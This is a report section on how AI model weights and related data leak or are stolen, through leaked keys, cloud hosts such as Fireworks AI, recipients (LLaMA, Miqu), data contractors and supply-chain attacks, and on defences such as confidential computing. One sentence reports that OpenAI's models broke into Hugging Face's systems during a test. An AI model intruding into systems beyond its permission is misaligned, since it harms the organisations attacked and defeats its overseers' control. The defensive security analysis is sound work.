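| ElevenLabs | Paid use of models that generate speech | Model access only |
| LangSmith, made by LangChain | Records of how an application uses AI models; sometimes a list of staff | Names of people to trick |
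| Weights & Biases | Records of training runs | Training data; sometimes saved models |
| Hugging Face | Models and data the key's owner can read | Possibly the weight files |

A key that only gives model access stops at the second step, though criminals can still resell it.

Wiz found a much larger leak in a deleted copy of a project, where a Hugging Face key gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz did not have permission to name. Anyone who can read a private model on Hugging Face can normally download it, so a thief could probably have taken these weights. Employees of the same company had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed the training data for many private models.

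Wiz doesn't report what the 1,000 models were or whether anyone else used the key. A company with that many private models was probably storing a lot of experiments, and some may have been slightly modified versions of models that anyone can download. Others may have been the company's main product.

Wiz documented one company, about 2 percent of those it checked, where a leaked key led to private models. It described only a few of its cases, so the true share may be higher. The study gives no evidence that 65 percent of these companies exposed their weights, and many companies on the list may have no valuable weights of their own.

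Leaked keys are also common outside AI companies. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), the security firm GitGuardian counted nearly 29 million secrets exposed on public GitHub in 2025, 34 percent more than the year before. Code written with AI assistants leaked secrets at about twice the rate of code that people wrote without them. A start-up that relies heavily on these assistants could therefore leak more secrets, whatever its size.

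Wiz did not compare AI companies with large technology companies or ordinary software firms. Its earlier search found exposed secrets at around 20 percent of the organisations it checked, but Wiz chose those organisations differently and did not claim that the sample was systematic. The difference between 20 and 65 percent may therefore come from a deeper search rather than worse security at AI companies.

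### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek made the more basic mistake of leaving a database without a password (Fortune, 2025). Wiz examined DeepSeek's defences from the outside because the company's R1 model was attracting so much attention. It found about 30 DeepSeek web addresses, most of which looked harmless, and then checked for less common types of connection. Two of these led to the database, which Wiz found within minutes.

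Anyone on the internet could have read, changed or deleted what the database held. One table contained more than a million log entries, the oldest from January 6. They included users' conversations in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Depending on the database's settings, an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the same server. Wiz didn't test this because it chose only to list the database's contents. It warned DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database.

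An amateur in RAND's lowest grade could have found and copied those logs. Wiz found no weight files and didn't try to use the keys, so the lapse doesn't show that an amateur could have taken unpublished weights. The keys matter more than R1's weights, which DeepSeek publishes. They might have given a thief access to other systems, but the thief would still have faced most of the same steps as someone with a key from GitHub.

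DeepSeek is also a poor example of a small company. Its model rivalled OpenAI's o1, one of the leading models of the time, although Wiz called the company a start-up. Anthropic left files open to the public a year later, but they were far less sensitive than the user conversations DeepSeek had exposed.

### Grades based on public scans

Several ratings are presented as direct comparisons of AI companies' security. The most widely quoted come from the Business Digital Index of Cybernews, an online security publication. According to Security Today's *Analysis of AI Tools Shows 85 Percent Have Been Breached* (2025), the index uses only public information. Researchers scan a company's websites and servers, consult search engines that list internet-connected devices, and look up the reputation of its web addresses.

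| What Cybernews rated | How many | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading providers of large language models | 10 | Half got an A; OpenAI got a D and Inflection AI an F |
| AI web tools with the most visits in February 2025 | 52 | Average 85 out of 100; 33% got an A, 41% a D or F |
| AI companies, in a wider ranking of trustworthiness | 500 | Average 32 out of 100 for security |

The first group shows no clear relation to size. OpenAI was among the largest of the ten and got a D. Business News Wales reports that only Anthropic and AI21 Labs, a much smaller developer, avoided major weaknesses in how they hosted their services. All ten had faults in how they encrypted web traffic. The researchers also found that 35 percent of employees at Perplexity and 33 percent at EleutherAI used passwords that had appeared in breaches. EleutherAI is a small research group, so a third of its staff may be only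 a few people.

Some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Tech.co's *Study* says that OpenAI had been breached 1,140 times. Hackers are very unlikely to have broken into OpenAI's network that often, so the figure probably includes much smaller events, such as the theft of an employee's password from another website. If so, a company with more employees will have a higher count even if its employees are just as careful as those at other companies.

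The letter grades for the 52 web tools probably don't follow the scale used in many American schools, where a D or F means a score below 70. If they did, the 59 percent of tools graded C or higher would need to average above 95 to bring the overall average to 85, but almost half of those tools got only a B or C.

The averages of 85 and 32 come from different rankings, so they can't show that security declined or that popular tools differ from the rest. Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* notes that the later ranking also relies on public information. A company might therefore score badly because it says little about its defences. Both large and small companies ranked well overall. According to DesignRush, Google's Gemini came first, followed by Krisp and Fireflies.ai, which make software for meetings.

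An outside scan can detect old software or a badly configured web server, both of which are useful to weak attackers, but not how many employees can copy the weights or whether anyone would notice a large transfer. A developer that gets an A on such a scan could still keep its weights in a folder that every engineer can read.

### What surveys say about small organisations

Evidence from outside AI better supports the common view that small organisations have weaker security. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) uses an August to October 2025 survey of 804 executives, security chiefs, academics and others in 92 countries. Small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient cyber resilience (the ability to limit the damage from an attack). They were also more likely to say they lacked security skills (46 percent, against 29 percent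 of large organisations). This fits the earlier argument that the fixed cost of a security team is a greater burden on a small firm.

For these comparisons, the Forum defines small as less than $250 million in annual revenue and large as more than $5.5 billion. Elsewhere it calls an employer small if it has 1,000 staff or fewer. An AI company with a few hundred staff may have a billion dollars in annual revenue, which would make it small by the second definition but not the first. The skills shortage could also be quite different at a well-funded AI start-up, which can offer salaries that a small manufacturer can't.

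Resilience in the survey varies by type of organisation as well as by size. The Forum reports insufficient resilience at 37 percent of non-governmental organisations and 23 percent of public bodies, compared with 11 percent of private companies. Many non-governmental organisations are small, so the effects of size and type overlap. But a small company may still be better prepared than a government office of the same size, which matters because developers share models with both.

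These are people's opinions of how well their organisations meet their own requirements. A small company that expects no serious attackers may set a low standard and report meeting it, while a large company's security chief may know about hundreds of unsolved problems and be less satisfied. The share of organisations that said they exceeded their requirements rose from 9 to 19 percent in a year when attacks seriously disrupted several large companies, including Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover.

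Security MEA's *ESET Reveals SMB Cyber Confidence Rises Amid AI Concerns* describes a survey by the security company ESET in which small and medium-sized businesses had become more confident about cybersecurity, although 45 percent reported an incident in the past 12 months and 14 percent reported more than one. Respondents may count anything from a blocked virus to the loss of a whole database as an incident. The 45 percent doesn't show that small firms have more incidents than large ones without a comparable figure for large firms.

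### Why the safer company can look worse

A study that records only whether a company has leaked anything can make a large company look worse than a small one even if its employees are more careful, because it has more employees, projects and machines, and so more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee of a 14-person start-up has a 2 percent chance of leaking a working key. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25 percent. At a company with 500 employees who each have a 0.2 percent chance, it is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

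The larger company does have a greater risk of at least one leak, but this is because it has more people, not because they have poor habits. A large company may therefore gain more from limiting what each key gives access to than from training its staff further.

Public breach records have another bias: they include only breaches that someone notices and discloses. Suppose 20 percent of small companies suffer a breach each year, half of those notice it, and half of the ones that notice disclose it. The records will then show breaches at 5 percent of small companies. If 10 percent of large companies suffer a breach, 90 percent of those notice it, and 80 percent of the ones that notice disclose it, the records will show breaches at 7.2 percent of large companies. Large companies would then appear more likely to suffer a breach, even though they are half as likely to.

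Nobody has measured these rates for AI companies. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) summarises a 2026 survey by the security company Bitdefender, which found that underreporting is common in general. Large companies also attract more attention from researchers and journalists. Wiz examined DeepSeek because the company had just become famous, and an obscure developer with the same open database might have left it open for months.

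Automatic detection of leaked keys also varies between providers. GitHub detects leaked keys for many established services and alerts the companies, but Wiz found that it did this much less for the popular Chinese AI platforms. Any new service has the same problem until someone adds its key format to the scanners. A small provider's keys may therefore stay exposed for longer, even if its staff and customers are no more careless than others.

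Small organisations in general report fewer skills and less resilience, and Wiz's experience suggests that small AI start-ups are slower to act on a warning. The evidence doesn't show that these start-ups leak keys more often than large developers, and Wiz's results, if anything, suggest they leak them less often. No available data compare how often small and large AI companies have weights stolen, because there is no suitable set of confirmed thefts.

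### What a fair comparison would need

A fair study would compare large and small companies that hold private weights of similar value. Comparing a frontier developer with a start-up that builds an application on someone else's model would not separate the effect of company size from the effect of having weights worth stealing. Researchers would have to search both groups equally thoroughly and report leaks per employee as well as per company. With the companies' permission, they would also test whether each leaked key gives access to model weights.

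The small number of companies makes breach rates hard to compare. A study would need about 200 companies in each group to detect a difference between yearly breach rates of 20 and 10 percent by the usual statistical standards. Far fewer than 200 large companies train advanced models. Splitting Wiz's sample in half would give about 24 companies per group, too few to reliably detect even a difference between 80 and 50 percent.

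A test that measures response time would get more information from each company. With the agreement of a few senior managers, an assessor could plant a realistic but harmless key in an employee's public project and record how many hours pass before the company notices and cancels it. Repeating this several times at each company would show whether small firms respond more slowly, and the results wouldn't depend on which companies choose to admit a breach.

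## Cloud hosts, customers and partners that hold copies of the weights

Other organisations often hold copies of a developer's model weights, so the weights can be stolen or leaked even if the developer limits which of its staff can read the file and cancels every leaked key within an hour. How well those copies are protected depends on who owns the machines, who holds the passwords and whose staff have access.

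### How one model becomes thousands of copies

A developer trains a model in only a few places, but once the model is on sale, every server that answers customers' requests needs the weights in its memory. If one copy takes up an eight-chip server, a service that runs on 40,000 AI chips has 5,000 copies in memory. The service also needs stored copies near each group of servers so that new servers can start quickly. Several clouds may offer the same model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic's Claude models.

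Serving systems also routinely make large transfers of weights, because hosts load them onto servers whenever demand rises. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, a server can load a one-terabyte file in 80 seconds. A thief inside the host's network could hide a copy among these transfers, but sending the file out of the network would still look unusual to anyone monitoring the traffic.

Serving machines only have to return text and can be limited to a short list of approved programs, so it could be harder to steal weights from a carefully built service than from the cluster where researchers work, even if the service holds far more copies.

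The table gives the usual division of control. Contracts and technical details vary.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who controls the software and keys | Whose staff might reach the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer | Developer's |
| Machines rented from a cloud | Cloud company | Developer | Developer's; cloud staff with access to the hardware |
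| Model sold through a cloud's own AI service | Cloud company | Mostly the cloud company | Cloud company's |
| Customised model at an inference provider | Provider, or a cloud it rents from | Provider | Provider's; the customer's; possibly the cloud's |
| Model on a customer's premises | Customer | Customer, unless the developer seals the system | Customer's |

In the third arrangement, the developer gives up the most control without handing the model to a final customer. According to the documentation for Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, Amazon copies a developer's model and software into accounts that the developer can't enter. This keeps customers' prompts private from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring that copy. RAND's third security level requires that no third-party service have access to the weights. Read strictly, that rule would exclude this arrangement,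 although Amazon may well guard the files better than many developers could.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

The fourth arrangement failed publicly in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, an American inference provider founded in 2022. Fireworks runs open models (models whose weights anyone can download) and helps customers train their own versions. It processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to a company announcement on the website of OTPP, an investor. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article, reports that it has over 10,000 customers and was valued at $17.5 billion in July.

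On October 6, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The attacker had reached settings that some customers stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Such settings often contain keys to other services. Fireworks published a first bulletin on October 9. According to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, the company at first found no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' models, datasets or personal information.

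The second intrusion came through an outside cloud company from which Fireworks rented machines for research and development. Fireworks hasn't named the company, which had a security incident on October 23. The next day, an intruder went through the provider to Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, according to Fireworks' notice, as reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

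Fireworks revised its bulletin on November 9 to report that the breach had affected customers' billing records and account details. In a small number of accounts, it also found an "impact" on stored secrets, datasets and what it called "incomplete models". Bloomberg's reporters attribute all of these losses to the first intrusion. The most detailed summary of the bulletin is *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. It gives a single list of the data stolen or exposed in the two intrusions, so it's unclear which models the attackers reached by which route.

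Fireworks found no impact on its main inference service or on two other products, the Training SDK and Nexus, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). If that is right, the attackers got in through the company's internal accounts and development machines but did not affect the servers that handle customer requests. Many copies of the weights in server memory may therefore matter less, at least to attackers of this kind, than a few copies on systems staff use.

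Fireworks blames a financially motivated group that steals and resells access to AI models, a practice Google's researchers also described. Bot Mutiny couldn't confirm this, and Fireworks hasn't said who was behind the second intrusion. If the company is right, the attackers were criminals at about RAND's OC3 level who wanted to use models and, in the process, reached customers' data and unfinished models.

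Afterwards, Fireworks replaced credentials, removed excess permissions, tightened its network and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for some jobs. It also moved one kind of training job to an isolated environment with extra protection. According to 杨's summary, Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

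### What happened to Fireworks' customers

The damage continued after that date, because some of what the attackers had taken opened doors elsewhere. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage folder that the two companies used to share data. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* follows the attacker from there:

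1. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, most of them from 2025. Some contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed.
2. With those, the attacker got into online tools that Cursor's staff use, and found old code, support data and more credentials.
3. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to replace an extension in Cursor's marketplace with a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code. The tampered version tried to open a permanent back door on users' computers.

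The false extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 people received it. Cursor detected the last malicious activity on November 1. Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems or customers' code repositories.

Cursor had followed good practice by making the original key read-only, but this didn't help much because the folder contained other working credentials. This was a real example of the indirect attack that RAND's examples suggested, except that, unexpectedly, the host was the weak point and its customers suffered. As far as public accounts show, no weights were at stake in Cursor's part of the incident, but a customer that trained its own model and kept a key to the weights in the same folder could have lost them.

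Gil reports in *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup* that Fireworks, an AI host, told Uber on October 9 that hackers had used stolen credentials to get into its account, and that by October 13 Uber had established that they had reached drivers' personal information. Notices in three American states cover a total of 7,870 people. The Russian business magazine Инк later put the total at almost 150,000. Nobody has explained publicly why Fireworks held driving licences. Uber may have been using them to train or test a model that reads documents.

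At Notion, a maker of note and document software, the attackers reached transcripts of customers' conversations with its AI assistant. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that less than 1 percent of workspaces were affected. Notion learned the extent of the breach in stages. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that on November 2 the affected data seemed to be synthetic test data. On November 6 Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and on November 8 the companies settled the final list.

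Three accounts of the losses grew over time. Fireworks's public bulletin first reported no evidence of access to models, but within a month it was revised to include "incomplete models". Notion's account changed from test data to real conversations in six days, and Uber knew about its drivers' data almost four weeks before Fireworks revised its bulletin. This could all have happened without bad faith, since investigators need time to read logs. But a host's early statement that it has found no evidence of access to models should carry little weight until the investigation is over.

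### Whether the attackers reached customers' weights

Some reports, including UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, called the exposed models "partially created". UNN is a Ukrainian news agency, and its English article retells the Bloomberg report. The phrase seems to be a paraphrase of Fireworks' "incomplete models" and adds no information.

The models very probably included customers' weights, because Fireworks found the impact in a limited set of accounts, and accounts on its platform belong to customers. Gil describes the models as belonging to those accounts. 杨 writes of unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, Инк lists model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, summarises the affected material as billing data and model weights. These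 writers all rely on the same bulletin, so their reports count as only one piece of evidence.

It is less certain that anyone stole the weights. Fireworks wrote of an "impact", which could mean that the attackers copied the files or only that they were able to. 杨's article uses both readings, listing data that the attackers had accessed under a heading about leaked data. Fireworks hasn't named the customers whose models were involved or said how many there were.

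"Incomplete" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the attackers took a copy saved before training finished. Training software saves the weights at intervals, and a copy from near the end often works almost as well as the final one. If it means that the attackers reached only some of the model's files, the copy might not run.

Even a complete copy would be worth much less than a frontier model, because Fireworks' customers mostly adapt open models, and anyone can already download most of what they use. What a customer adds may be a separate small file, called an adapter, that adjusts the public weights. Such a file is easier to steal because it is small. Under RAND's suggested limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief could copy out a 500-megabyte adapter in 52 days, but would need centuries to copy a full frontier model.

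### Hugging Face and the walls between customers

A host saves money by running many customers' work on the same machines, and each customer relies on the host to keep the others out. In 2024, researchers at Wiz showed that two hosts had done a poor job of keeping customers out of each other's work.

The first was Hugging Face, where anyone could upload a model and have the company run it. In some older formats, a model file can contain commands that run when a computer opens it. Wiz uploaded such a file, and Hugging Face's server ran the commands. The researchers then obtained credentials for the wider cluster of machines, which could have given them access to other customers' models. In a separate service, Spaces, they could have reached a shared store of software that other customers' applications used.

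The second was Replicate, which ran models in containers meant to keep each customer's software separate. Wiz put its own code in a container and found a connection to a queue that handled many customers' requests. The researchers could have read or changed other customers' requests and results by inserting messages into the queue, and they concluded that an attacker could have exposed private models.

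Both companies fixed the flaws before Wiz published. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* notes that Hugging Face worked with Wiz on its repairs. There is no sign that a criminal had used either flaw. Wiz looked for weaknesses at these two hosts and found serious ones at both, which suggests that they weren't rare at the time but doesn't show how common they are now.

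Later in 2024, Hugging Face had an actual intrusion and found that someone might have read some of the secrets customers had stored in Spaces, including keys to Hugging Face itself. The company cancelled the keys it knew about, removed a type of key shared across a whole organisation, and began moving customers to keys with narrower permissions. Six months earlier, the security firm Lasso had found more than 1,600 working or exposed Hugging Face keys there and on GitHub. One such key can give a thief access to a company's private models, as with the leaked key that Wiz later found.

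The breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, went further into the company's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials among what the intruders reached, but no weights. The company also found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts, which would have spread altered models to everyone who downloaded them. That finding doesn't show whether anyone copied a private model.

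Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs did not have to pass through another AI company. Sending such logs to an outside service would create another copy of the credentials.

### What ratings of cloud companies measure

Most customers cannot test a host's security themselves. A partial substitute is ClusterMAX, the research firm SemiAnalysis's rating of companies that rent out AI chips. Its second edition, from November 2025, graded 84 providers on ten subjects, including price, reliability, networking, storage and security. SemiAnalysis rents machines from the providers and interviews their customers, so the rating is better founded than a scan of public websites.

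Each provider gets only one overall grade, however, so speed and reliability can make up for mediocre security. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI hardware, got the only top grade in 2025. Amazon and Google got lower grades, but few people would conclude that their security is worse than that of most smaller clouds.

The lower end is more useful for judging security. SemiAnalysis marked down providers that lacked even a basic outside audit such as SOC 2, in which an accountant checks a company's security controls. Such an audit confirms that certain procedures exist but doesn't involve trying to break in, so a company can pass and still have the kind of flaw that Wiz found at Replicate. But if a provider has never had one, its customers have to trust it entirely.

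These providers often have the lowest prices, which gives small developers short of money a reason to choose them. Renting from a cloud improves a small firm's security only if the cloud itself is well secured. Well-funded companies can also be exposed through their providers. At Fireworks, the intruder got in through a provider that has not been named, so its grade, if it has one, is unknown.

### Two models that recipients leaked

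Both of the leaks that RAND counted began with people whom the developer had trusted with a copy.

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. It gave the weights to approved researchers at universities, companies, governments and other organisations who accepted a licence for non-commercial research. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on the forum 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect.

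Nobody has publicly identified who posted the files. An approved researcher is the most likely source, which would make this a leak, but somebody could have stolen a researcher's copy. Meta's own machines don't seem to have been involved. The more people a developer approves, the less it can know about any one of them. As an illustration, if each of 1,000 recipients had a 0.5 percent chance of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99 percent.

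The harm from the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights is hard to measure, because five months later Meta let almost anyone download a successor, Llama 2. Hobbyists got the leaked models running on ordinary laptops within days, so the leak helped open research even though it was a failure of control. Some people at the time thought Meta had half expected it.

Mistral's leak came from a much smaller group of people with access. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that it performed well and resembled Mistral's products. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was compressed, with each weight stored less precisely to save space, but it still worked well enough for people to compare it with the best models available.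 This supports RAND's advice to assume that a thief can manage with much less than the full file.

Mensch said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify which recipient a file was given to. He didn't say whether it helped Mistral find the source. A watermark can help prove whose copy leaked, and a customer who knows about it has a reason to be more careful. But it can't prevent a leak, and it's less useful against a government or a customer that can't pay for the damage.

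Mistral treated the leak lightly in public, suggesting in a comment on the page that the poster might credit the company. A company can do this when it already has a newer model on sale. If a model could help people make weapons, a leak by an enthusiastic employee of a customer or partner would be as dangerous as theft by a spy, and the developer's background checks on its own staff would not prevent it.

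### Copies in government laboratories and on customers' premises

Customers who handle secrets often refuse to send them to outside servers, so developers send the model to the customer. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists there and at two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos planned to move Venado to a classified network.

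A machine on a classified network, behind armed guards and used by people with security clearances, has several of the protections that RAND lists for its two highest security levels. Few AI companies can match that. The laboratory is also a top target for the most capable foreign intelligence services, and adding a frontier model makes it a little more attractive to them. People are still a weak point. In 2006, police searching a home near Los Alamos in a drugs case found classified documents that a contractor's archive worker had taken from the laboratory, partly on a memory stick. Memory sticks were then too small to hold a frontier model's weights, but a small drive today could hold them.

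Commercial customers are more varied. A large part of Mistral's business, and of the Canadian company Cohere's, is selling private installations to banks, manufacturers and public bodies. Since 2025, Google has offered its Gemini models on machines that it delivers to the customer's building, some with no internet connection. Google encrypts the model while it is running, so the customer has the hardware but cannot simply copy the file.

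Keeping weights offline protects them from attackers who scan the internet for open servers, but the developer then can't see who uses the model, install urgent security updates remotely or notice that somebody is copying the file. A bank with a large security department may find this trade-off acceptable. But a copy held by a small public agency, whose staff may not know that the file is worth stealing, could be the least secure in existence, and the developer would have no routine way to find out how weak its security is.

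### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

RAND counted LLaMA and, arguably, Miqu as leaks of leading models by early 2024, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known cases of confirmed weight theft as of December 2025. These statements are consistent because, as far as anyone knows, both models were leaked rather than stolen.

The Safety Report's finding is best read as covering leading general-purpose models, because a smaller company had probably already lost some weights to thieves. In October 2022, NovelAI, an American company that offers AI writing and image tools, announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other code repositories. The announcement mentioned software and source code, but the files that then spread online also included the weights of its image generator, an adapted version of the public model Stable Diffusion. Hobbyists used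 those weights for years. This case is the closest match to the common fear about small firms, because the attackers got in through code repositories and took a model that was private, useful and cheap to run.

The Fireworks breaches may have added a second such case in 2026, if the attackers copied the incomplete models. Neither case involves a frontier developer's weights. By mid-November 2026, no developer, government or security company had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading model, so the Safety Report's finding still held for those models.

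How reassuring this is depends on whether a theft would become known. A state that stole a leading model would use it quietly, and the developer would have strong reasons not to announce the loss. Thefts for publicity or free use are easier to detect because the files appear online. The public record therefore gives some confidence that there has been no large, open leak of a current frontier model, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one has been secretly copied.

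Of the four cases in which private weights escaped or may have escaped, two were through recipients, one through a host, one through a small developer's own systems, and none through a large developer's own systems. This fits the view that copies held outside the large developers are easier targets. But four cases are too few to calculate rates from, and a host like Fireworks may disclose a loss that a large developer would not.

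### Encrypting weights while a model runs

A developer can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and they normally sit in memory unencrypted, where a host's administrator could copy them. Confidential computing is designed to protect the weights while they are in use.

The processor encrypts a program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so other software on the machine, including the host's own management system, can read only scrambled data. When the machine starts, the chip also produces a signed statement of which software is running, a step called attestation. The weights are stored encrypted, and the developer's key server sends the key to decrypt them only if the statement shows that the software is the approved version.

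Nvidia first offered confidential computing on its H100 graphics processor. The H100 encrypts data passing between it and the main processor, but its own memory stays unencrypted behind hardware barriers. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells confidential computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for typical language-model requests and almost none for large models. Loading a model takes longer because the weights have to pass through the encrypted connection. Engineers also lose some of their usual debugging tools, because those work by reading memory.

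An attacker with physical access to a server can defeat this protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the encrypted traffic and worked out the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. With these keys they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, including machines with Nvidia's processors. The equipment cost less than $1,000, which RAND's weakest attacker could afford, although that attacker would lack the necessary skill. Intel and AMD say these features are not designed to stop physical attacks.

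Confidential computing therefore protects better against remote intruders and a host's ordinary administrators than against someone with physical access to the machine and time to take it apart. This is awkward for on-premises sales, where the customer has that access. In 2024, RAND recommended confidential computing as one of its most important measures, but thought RAND's highest security level would also need a new, tamper-proof device.

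CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues propose for rented machines, instead obfuscates the weights in memory, so that someone who copies them gets numbers that don't work as they are. In a simplified example, one layer of a model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. The developer picks a secret table Q that has an inverse and stores only W′ = WQ. The software then calculates W′(Q⁻¹x), which equals Wx, so the model's answers don't change. A thief who takes W′ without Q gets a layer that produces nonsense.

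Disguising the weights helps only if undoing the disguise requires something missing from the stolen copy. Shuffling the neurons of a layer and making the matching change in the next layer doesn't help, because the file looks different but runs exactly as before, so a thief could use it as is. A disguise that requires the inverse transform Q⁻¹ to undo it also fails if Q⁻¹ is in the same memory as the weights, because a thorough thief would copy both.

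Obfuscation also takes extra computing time. In the example, if W and Q are square tables of the same size, multiplying by Q⁻¹ takes as much work as the layer itself, which doubles the computation. Disguises that need less computation are possible but give an attacker more regularity to exploit, particularly if the model resembles a public one. However, a developer may be able to use obfuscation on hardware without confidential computing, and it can serve as a second barrier on hardware that has it.

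The next table sets both defences against the attackers that hosts and recipients face. The entries are inferences from how the methods work.

| Attacker | Confidential computing | Memory obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Host's administrator who copies a server's memory | Usually stops the copy from being readable | Makes the copy hard to use if the secret is elsewhere |
| Another customer on the same machine | Usually stops it | Same |
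| Someone who attaches a device to the hardware | Doesn't reliably stop it | Depends on whether the device also captures the secret |
| Intruder with the developer's or host's valid credentials | Stops it only if those credentials can't release the keys | Little help if the credentials give access to the stored originals |
| Recipient who is allowed to hold a readable copy | No help | No help |

The incidents in this section mostly fall in the last two rows. The first Fireworks intruder used real internal credentials, so a system that checks credentials would have treated that person as an employee. Encryption in use might have helped more against the second, because a key server that releases keys only to approved software could have refused the intruder's unauthorised program. This would have protected the weights, but it would have protected Uber's and Notion's data only if Fireworks had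 encrypted that data in the same way. Meta and Mistral gave their recipients unencrypted files. To prevent those two leaks, they would have had to offer the model only on sealed machines, and recipients who wanted to study or adapt the weights might well have refused.

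## Data contractors, testers and software suppliers with access but no copy

Encrypting weights does little to reduce the risks from firms that never hold them, such as data contractors, outside testers and software suppliers. An intruder at one of these firms may still be able to use a private model or learn how its developer trains it.

### What these firms do and hold

The data contractor Mercor, a three-year-old start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to help produce training data. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. Besides the data, a contractor like this usually holds personal records of everyone it recruits and knows something about its customers' unannounced projects.

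Developers may turn off some safeguards for outside testers, because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides how well the model can hack. A tester's account can therefore do more damage than an ordinary customer's if misused, although neither includes a copy of the weights.

Few organisations can do this work at the highest level. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian article based on CNBC's reporting, mentions METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, an Israeli company with about 35 employees.

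Software suppliers can expose a developer's internal conversations. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that security testers got into Anthropic's workspace on the chat service Slack in October 2026 by exploiting flaws in third parties' systems. He adds that OpenAI also relies on Slack.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

The open-source tool LiteLLM often handles companies' keys to AI services. In March 2026, attackers inserted code into it that stole credentials from the systems running it. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack exposed more than 2,500 organizations and affected 434,000 software pipelines, the automated jobs that build and test programs. An AI system wrote that summary, so the figures need some caution, but Mercor also said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

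Mercor was the first victim to confirm a breach officially, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a running log of the attacks. Researchers connect the group TeamPCP with the LiteLLM attack, but a different group, using the name Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's data. The claimed amount was hundreds of gigabytes according to The Record, and roughly 4 terabytes according to Particle.news' *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Breach Tied to LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack*. Lapsus$ had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to sell the data.

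It isn't clear how the two groups were connected. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* states as fact that Lapsus$ deliberately targeted Mercor through the LiteLLM compromise. Mercor confirmed the connection with LiteLLM but did not immediately answer The Record's questions about Lapsus$.

Reports differ on what the thieves learned about developers, which is the most important question for those companies. Fortune described the exposure of customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. Two days later, The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) treated the exposure of training methods as established. If The Next Web is right, one breach exposed the know-how of several competing developers. RAND's 2026 report treats such know-how as a target in its own right.

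Meta paused its projects with Mercor after the breach, which left some of the people working on them unable to log hours. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether its training data had been exposed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also investigated, and that a class action lawsuit covers more than 40,000 people.

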